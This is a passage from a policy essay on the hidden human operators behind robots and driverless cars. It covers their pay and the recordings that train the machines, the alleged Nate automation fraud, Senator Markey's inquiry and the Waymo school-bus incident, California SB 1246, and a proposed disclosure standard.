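An employer can also move the work to a country where wages are lower, so an industry can shrink worldwide while a low-wage country gains jobs. Headcount in Manila alone would therefore be weak evidence of whether machines need less help.

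### Pay for the hour, with nothing for the recording

A larger fleet makes an operator's recordings more valuable but leaves the hourly wage unchanged. If a month of recordings from the 60 people in Manila reduces the help that every robot needs by 5%, it saves the wages of three people in a fleet of 300 robots and 160 people in a fleet of 16,000, assuming those robots need as much help as today's.

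In Farboodi and colleagues' model, producers share data freely and wages cover only the task workers do, not the data. Ansari and colleagues assume a competitive market that pays data workers for the capability they add, but they still expect simple work to earn little more than general labour does anywhere in the world, with a premium only for scarce judgment. Most shelf-robot operators would probably be at the lower-paid end, since a company can train new ones.

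The type of contract can affect pay as much as skill does. HR Grapevine reports that super raters hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 an hour, about a third less than the $28 to $32 earned by those GlobalLogic hired directly for the same programme.

Unpaid waiting time also lowers workers' hourly pay. The Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

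Remote operators have to wait for calls. If an employer paid them $15 an hour only for time spent helping, an operator who was busy for a quarter of the shift would earn $3.75 for each hour on duty. Under a contract that covers the whole shift, the company pays for the waiting time.

In the same survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. These beliefs, collected by organisations that campaign for such workers, can't show how many jobs will be lost, but they can affect how willingly people share what they know.

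### Holding back skill

Professionals are more reluctant to share their skills with AI than with people. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested this with 61 full-time professionals in marketing, sales, human resources and management. Each worked through a simulated problem, such as negotiating a discount that exceeded their authority. Software then turned their output, reasoning and conversations into a reusable summary of their skill. The researchers told some participants that other professionals would use the material and the rest that AI systems would.

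Participants were less likely to authorise use by AI. They worried about losing control and being replaced, and said that credit and continued control would make them more willing. Among those who agreed to share, the choice of materials did not differ significantly between the two groups. The decision was simulated, so no participant's job depended on it.

An operator in a headset can't refuse in the same way, since the system records every hand movement in the rescue. But operators can skip extra work, such as the full demonstration that Ankile and colleagues asked for after a large mistake. Operators who have other robots waiting or are paid by the number of calls they clear have good reason to skip it. A company that wants this more useful recording has to pay for the time it takes.

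### What a worker leaves behind

Ekelhart and colleagues use the term expertise capture for the way workers' judgment becomes part of AI systems that their employers control. Employers have always kept ordinary records of work, but these systems also let them keep applying a worker's skill after the worker has left.

An operator's contribution becomes harder to identify and remove at each stage of training. A recording of an operator picking up a fallen can begins as a file with a date and a name. Engineers then mix it with other files in a training set, where they can still delete it if they kept track of its source. Training on the set changes the model's adjustable values, and nobody can reliably pick out one person's part in those changes. If Telexistence's recordings help to train a humanoid, the operator's work will influence a machine that the operator never controlled.

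Ekelhart and colleagues propose recording who contributed each piece of knowledge when it enters the system, separating a worker's general know-how from the employer's confidential material where possible, and agreeing on a procedure for when a worker leaves. They acknowledge that the employer also has a claim, because it pays for the system and supplies much of the knowledge.

The proposals fit office staff better than remote operators. A salesperson who leaves may lose a collection of prompts and examples that made the job easier, while an operator keeps the manual skill and has little use for old videos of fallen cans. But that skill is now less scarce, because the company needs fewer people who have it. Giving the operator a copy of the recordings would not change that, and deleting them would help only if the company also retrained its models without them.

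### Royalties, and an unexpected result

A royalty would give operators a share of what their recordings earn. Suppose a company paid one cent into a pool for every hour that a robot was in service, and divided the pool equally among the 60 people who made the first recordings. With 300 robots running day and night, each person would receive about $440 a year. With 16,000 robots, each would receive about $23,000. Dividing the pool equally avoids measuring each person's effect on the model, which Ekelhart and colleagues consider very hard to do. A royalty would also give operators a reason to make their recordings useful for training.

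The company would still have to decide how long to pay. If recordings lose a fifth of their value every year, as in the worked example of Ansari and colleagues' formula, a fair royalty might shrink at the same rate, to about a third of its original size after five years. If the recordings never go out of date, the case for ending the royalty is weaker.

In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) use a model to show that people paid for their data can still lose work because of it. They model an online marketplace that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside output from an AI trained on both. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her.

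In an invented example, the weaker creator needs $100 a month to stay on the marketplace. If the marketplace pays nothing for data, she must earn the $100 from sales, so the marketplace keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to find buyers. If the marketplace must share its AI revenue and her share is $120, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The marketplace can then raise the price of creators' work and push buyers towards the AI, whose price and quality have not changed. She loses all her sales but is better off, while consumers as a group are worse off.

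The result doesn't carry over directly to remote operators. It depends on the creator's power to withdraw her data, but the company keeps an operator's recordings even if the operator resigns. The company therefore doesn't need to protect an operator's job to keep the recordings, so a royalty would not remove any protection. It might even slow automation slightly, because every robot-hour would cost more.

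If departing operators had a legal right to make a company delete their recordings and retrain its models, the company would have to keep them content, either by preserving their jobs or by paying for the recordings. If a royalty were enough to stop operators from withdrawing their recordings, the company could cut the jobs and keep the data. Lawmakers who wanted to protect both income and employment would need a separate rule for each.

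### Severance and the contractor's problem

Severance pay is simpler, because a worker has to show only that the job ended, not that a particular recording helped end it. It is also a familiar remedy. TikTok's lump sum in Dublin included a month's pay for every year of service.

Outsourcing makes severance harder to collect from the company that benefits. Astro Robotics employs the operators in Manila, while Telexistence builds the robots and passes on the data. GlobalLogic's raters had the same problem when Google referred questions about them to GlobalLogic. If the client ended the contract, the contractor would owe any severance just as it lost the contract's income.

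A client could instead pay into a fund while its fleet was growing. In the table of growth and decline above, the operators work about 657 person-years from year 0 to year 4. If the client paid in the equivalent of 5% of their wages over that period, the fund would hold about 33 person-years of pay. The 175 or so people whose jobs disappear by year 8 would each get a little over two months' pay. Matching the five months in the Berlin example would take about 11% of wages over the same period.

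## Who is told about the operators, and who should be

Operators can bargain over their recordings only if they know what the company does with them. Investors who don't know about the remote work may pay too much for the company, and customers may not realise that a stranger can see into their kitchens. American law protects investors much better than it protects customers or operators.

### Investors and the Nate case

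Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018 and promoted it as a way to buy from any online shop with one tap, with AI choosing the size, filling in the card and address details and confirming the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the software completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases on its own. Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

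Prosecutors say Saniger hid this from most of Nate's own staff as well as from investors. He allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret, calling it a "trade secret". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025), adds that he allegedly staged transactions for investors. In autumn 2021 he had engineers build simple bots to place some of the orders, after repeatedly saying that Nate used none.

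Saniger told prospective investors that the app was fully automated except for "edge cases" in which the AI failed and people took over. If the allegations are true, people handled almost every purchase. Companies whose machines do most of the work describe their operators in much the same words, so outsiders can't tell the difference without knowing how often people step in.

Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. The prosecutors' claims are still allegations.

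AI washing is misstating to investors or customers what a product's AI does. Prosecutors can charge it under existing fraud laws. They charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a parallel civil case, alleges that the fraud ran from at least spring 2019 to December 2022.

The SEC bases its case partly on Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A person breaks the rule by making an untrue statement of material fact when selling securities, or by leaving out a material fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The person must also have intended to deceive or, in most courts' view, been reckless. The SEC also relies on the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which require only carelessness.

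An automation rate can be material to investors even if every customer gets the right order. Suppose a contractor costs $6 an hour and takes five minutes to place an order. Each order then costs 50 cents in wages, whether the company handles a thousand or ten million. Software costs a lot to build but very little per order. An investor who pays for a software business and gets one that relies on contractors has bought a company whose wage bill grows with every order. DLA Piper argues more cautiously that claims about AI imply low costs and easy growth, which may matter to investors even when cruder methods deliver the service as advertised.

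Rule 10b-5 does not require a company to disclose its automation rate. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. A startup may therefore say nothing about its call centre, but if it tells investors that the product works without people, as Presto did in its filings, it must also disclose the workers involved.

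Deceiving investors also harms legitimate startups because it diverts capital from them, as Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney, said. A rival that admitted to placing half its orders by hand would have looked far less automated than Nate, even though it would have been far more automated.

### Seven companies refuse to give a rate

Passengers and other road users have no equivalent of Rule 10b-5. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies that run driverless vehicles 14 questions about their remote staff, including how often those staff help a vehicle and how often their input changes its plan. At the end of March, his office reported that every company had refused to disclose the frequency.

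| Company | Reply on how often remote staff help |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies; details are proprietary, but the company would brief the senator privately |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, can't be compared with other companies' and is confidential |
| Motional | Described which problems remote staff deal with, but not how many |
| Nuro | A detailed public answer could weaken security, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
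| Tesla | Skipped the question, and cited trade secrets for whatever it had left out |
| Waymo | The rate is a trade secret, and the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding performance |
| Zoox | Explained when staff help, but gave no number |

The companies were more open about some subjects than others. When Markey's staff followed up in March, four companies gave figures for the delay on the link between vehicle and operator. May Mobility even gave its worst case, half a second.

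Waymo said that the number of requests isn't material to understanding how well its software performs, but also that disclosing it would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if competitors could learn about that progress from the number, so could the public. Waymo has a fair point about raw requests, since its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the car's plan, and that figure would exclude the requests the cars resolved alone.

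The companies' better argument is that their vehicles are safe without help. Aurora said that if nobody answers a lorry's request for help, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. On this view, how often vehicles get help affects the company's costs and the customer's journey time, but not safety. This argument covers requests that go unanswered, but not those that an operator answers wrongly.

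### A wrong answer about a school bus

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes what happened next. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed illegally, five with human drivers, and there was no crash.

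All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case suggests that this safeguard works better for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. But if the car sends an agent a question about whether a bus has its signals on, the software may have been unable to tell, and it would then have little basis for rejecting the answer.

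In his report, Markey asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan. Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, the subject of two of the report's five findings, therefore played no part in this error, and a rule keeping all agents in the United States would not have prevented it. A short delay would not explain much either, because the bus was stopped with its lights flashing.

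The cars had illegally passed stopped school buses before. By the time Waymo issued a recall in December to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In January the software stopped the car, but a person's answer led it to drive on. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

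Nobody outside Waymo can work out from this incident how reliable its agents are. One wrong answer that day would be an error rate of 0.1% if they answered 1,000 questions, and 0.001% if they answered 100,000. Either figure would be a minimum, because this error came to light partly because the bus had cameras to film drivers who ignore its stop arms, and a wrong answer about a parked lorry leaves no such evidence.

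### What lawmakers have done since

With the report, Markey sent a letter asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to investigate remote assistance. The letter from Markey's office (2026) concedes that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. In its press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill on operators' location, connection delays, qualifications and reporting. There is no sign that he has. In January, before the inquiry began, he had introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which, according to Markey's office (2026), would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. A car that remote staff failed to rescue might appear in those reports as a stoppage, but the thousands they did rescue would not.

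California has gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect in July 2028. It requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). According to its opening findings, anyone who provides "remote input" must also be in the country, but the binding section covers only people who drive. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so it could presumably keep its agents in the Philippines.

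An earlier version of the bill seems to have gone further. GovBuddy's summary, which does not match the final text, lists a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger cars. For Waymo's fleet of 3,000, that would have meant about 1,000 people on duty, instead of the 70 or so it reported in February. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill placed the same requirements on remote assistants and remote drivers, whose tasks differ widely. The final text treats the two jobs differently on location.

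From 2028, companies will have to send the state quarterly records of crashes, immobilised vehicles and how quickly their local technicians respond. The Department of Motor Vehicles will publish a summary for each company. Companies must also have enough remote staff to answer every request immediately, but they do not have to report the number of requests.

The law reflects what firefighters and police need to know. In *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's sponsor in the state senate recalls a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 that reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars. Emergency crews who tried to reach driverless-car companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. A fire crew behind a stalled car needs someone to answer the phone, not figures on how often such cars ask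 for advice on an ordinary day. A city deciding whether to allow more cars needs those figures, because cars that often depend on remote staff are more likely to stall together when the connection fails.

### What customers can find out

A passenger in a driverless car may want to know whether a remote worker can see or hear them. The companies' replies to Markey differ. Motional said its agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the car. Tesla's operators can talk with passengers who ask for help. Waymo's agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably means looking inside. May Mobility said it does not keep the raw data streamed to its agents once a session ends, but it also said it records their screens throughout each shift, and those recordings may well contain the same images.

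A household robot shows its operator far more. 1X has been open about this with buyers, who book each expert session themselves. But other people in the house, such as a child, a lodger or a visiting plumber, may not have agreed to the sessions. Someone wearing only a towel might be comfortable walking past a robot, but not if they knew a stranger in an office was watching through it.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 it alleged that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used recordings to train algorithms without consent. Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from the videos at issue. A robot company that misled customers about who watches them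 could therefore lose part of its trained system as well as money.

European law requires more notice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that films a customer must say why it is collecting the data, what kinds of recipient will get the data and whether the data will leave the European Union. A shop could meet that duty by writing that it shares video with service providers abroad, without telling shoppers that someone might replay footage of them putting an item back on the shelf. The company also does not always need consent, since it may sometimes rely on what the regulation calls legitimate interests.

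Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty does not extend to telling them about human operators. The Act set August 2, 2026 as its start date. Applied to a drive-through system like Presto's first version, it would require the restaurant to tell customers that the voice was an AI, but not to mention the agent abroad who entered every order. It would require no disclosure when a call-centre worker booked a table for a Duplex user, because the restaurant was talking to a person.

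Lawmakers wrote the rule for machines that pass as people, and neither the AI Act nor American federal law similarly requires anyone to reveal a person who passes as a machine. General rules against misleading advertising might apply if a company called its product "fully automatic", but they don't require a company that makes no such claim to mention its operators.

Some customers would welcome knowing that people work behind an AI product. European data protection law gives people a right to human involvement in certain important decisions that software makes alone, because lawmakers thought a person might catch its mistakes. A shopper might feel reassured to learn that someone had checked a doubtful bill, but a company that hides its reviewers can't find out whether its customers feel this way.

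### Recorded without knowing why

Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. In October 2026, three men handed out head-mounted cameras and smart glasses at the factory. It was the third time somebody had told her to wear a camera. She learned from a reporter that the recordings of her hands help to train robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026).

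Whether workers know what their recordings are for doesn't depend on where they work. Kirubakaran is not a remote operator, since she works in the same building as the people who hand out the cameras and no robot is in use. The hotel employee in Seoul who teaches a robot to fold napkins also works on site, but knows what the sessions are for. An operator in Manila almost certainly notices that a headset is tracking their hands, but might not know that the recordings go to a startup in San Francisco.

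Because she did not know, she could not ask for extra pay, refuse, or start learning another trade. "I only know how to do this job," she told NPR. She works six days a week from about nine to six and earns $90 a month, or about 38 cents an hour. Robot developers want millions of hours of such footage. Doubling her pay whenever the camera was on would cost about $380,000 per million hours recorded, which is small compared with the cost of developing a robot.

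Her job may be safer than a packer's in a richer country. Astha Kapoor, who co-founded the Aapti Institute and calls the practice exploitation, told NPR that humans are cheaper than robots. Ravi Shankar agrees that robots would cost more than people in India, though he runs Objectways, a company in Karur that collects such footage and sells it to AI developers. If they are right, her recordings could be used to replace workers somewhere else, but she still has a reason to know what they are for.

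Secrecy also seems unnecessary for collecting the data. Objectways has a mock house where employees record themselves chopping onions and doing other chores, and it pays Americans to film their own housework. These people know that making recordings is the job. The factory workers could see the cameras too, so telling them the purpose would hardly have made their behaviour less natural.

In the European Union, an employer who filmed staff for this purpose would have to tell them. India passed a data protection law in 2023, but its main duties do not apply until 2027. Even then, employers may process staff data without consent "for the purposes of employment". India's regulator and courts would have to decide whether that phrase covers footage sold to a robot developer.

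### A disclosure standard

Under the standard proposed below, each of these groups would learn what it needs to know for the decision it has to make.

| Audience | What the company would disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and others on camera | Whether a person can see, hear or control the product, from which country, and whether recordings train it | Before purchase or entry, with a light or sound when someone connects |
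| Regulators and the public | How often remote staff step in, by kind of help, and known incidents that followed a wrong answer | Every quarter |
| Investors | The same figures, with the wage cost of remote work per unit sold | Before they invest |
| Operators and other recorded workers | What the recordings are for, who receives them, and any extra pay | Before recording starts |
| Viewers of a robot video | Whether anyone steered or helped the robot, and how many attempts it took | On the video |

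A household robot could show a light whenever a remote operator is connected, much as a laptop does when its camera is on. The light would help because a notice read two years ago is easy to forget, and visitors never saw it. It would not cover recordings that a remote worker reviews later, so customers would need to know about those in advance.

Robot videos should state how often the robot succeeds, as well as whether it was autonomous. The Just Tech essay describes a humanoid that failed for months to take the cap off a bottle, then managed it one night. That success became one second of a demo video. Even if nobody steered the robot on that attempt, the clip would mislead viewers about how often it worked. A robot with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so a film crew can probably get the shot by repeating the attempt.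 A caption such as "unaided, one success in 300 attempts" would give viewers both facts.

The label also has to cover helpers who are off camera. The essay describes a robot race where two engineers held a frame to catch the humanoid if it fell, while two more steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator filmed only the robot.

Companies could meet most of this standard without revealing anything useful to a competitor, for example by telling a passenger that a person can speak through the car's loudspeaker, or telling a packer what her camera is for. Their objections mainly concern the published rate.

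### Trade secrets

A company has a legitimate interest in keeping some operating data private. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and a rival could use that detail to see where its cars struggle. Nuro could reasonably worry about publishing the address of a control room or the design of its network. One national figure each quarter, published a few months late, would reveal much less. A competitor could use it to judge roughly how good the software was, but not to learn how to build it.

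Some companies already publish more sensitive material. Readers can learn more about the weak points of Motional's technology from its figures on stationary obstacles than they could from an overall rate. Waymo and Zoox let the federal regulator publish the descriptions in their crash reports. Collecting the figures would take little work, because all seven companies told Markey that they log or record remote assistance.

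If a figure really is too sensitive to publish, an outside auditor could check it. The auditor that inspected Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 spent several days at one of its sites, and could have certified that requests per mile had fallen by the amount the company claimed without revealing the rates themselves. If the allegations against Saniger are true, an auditor with access to Nate's dashboard would have found the problem in an afternoon.

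### Misleading comparisons

May Mobility's worry about misleading comparisons has a precedent, since people used California's disengagement reports to rank companies. They would probably use a new table of remote sessions the same way, regardless of any footnotes.

But people also draw false conclusions when companies publish nothing, as they did from the old figure for Amazon's checkout-free shops. A dated figure with a stated definition would have given reporters something better to quote. Regulators could reduce the harm from misleading comparisons by publishing each company's results over time on its own page, instead of putting all the companies in a single table. Newspapers would still build the table, but anyone who checked the source would see why it was unreliable.

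### The cost of going first

A company that publishes its rate alone will look worse than rivals that don't. After Cruise disclosed its figures in 2023, the headlines were about Cruise, and nobody could tell whether its competitors did better.

Economists have an argument that companies should end up disclosing how often they need remote help without being required to. Suppose seven companies need help 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 times per 100 miles, and the public assumes that any silent company is average, at 4. The companies at 1, 2 and 3 gain by publishing. The average of those still silent is now 5.5, so the companies at 4 and 5 publish too. That raises the average to 6.5, so the company at 6 also publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and the public can infer that it is the worst.

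Yet all seven real companies have stayed silent. The argument assumes that companies use the same unit, and that the public can trust the figures and treats silence as a bad sign. None of this holds for remote assistance. Companies disagree about when a session begins, nobody audits the rate, and few passengers know the rate exists. A rule could supply the common definition and the audit, and could require every company to publish on the same day so that none had to go first.

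A published rate would also reward companies for making their cars request help less often, whether or not the cars had improved. The Waymo in Austin correctly stopped and requested help. A car designed to keep the rate low might have driven past the bus without doing so, and the error would have counted as a mile without human help.

For this reason a regulator should not fine companies for a high rate of requests or set a maximum. It should also publish the rate beside the errors that cars make without requesting help, such as illegally passing school buses. If requests and those errors both fall, the software is probably improving, but if errors rise as requests fall, the company may have set its cars to request help less often.
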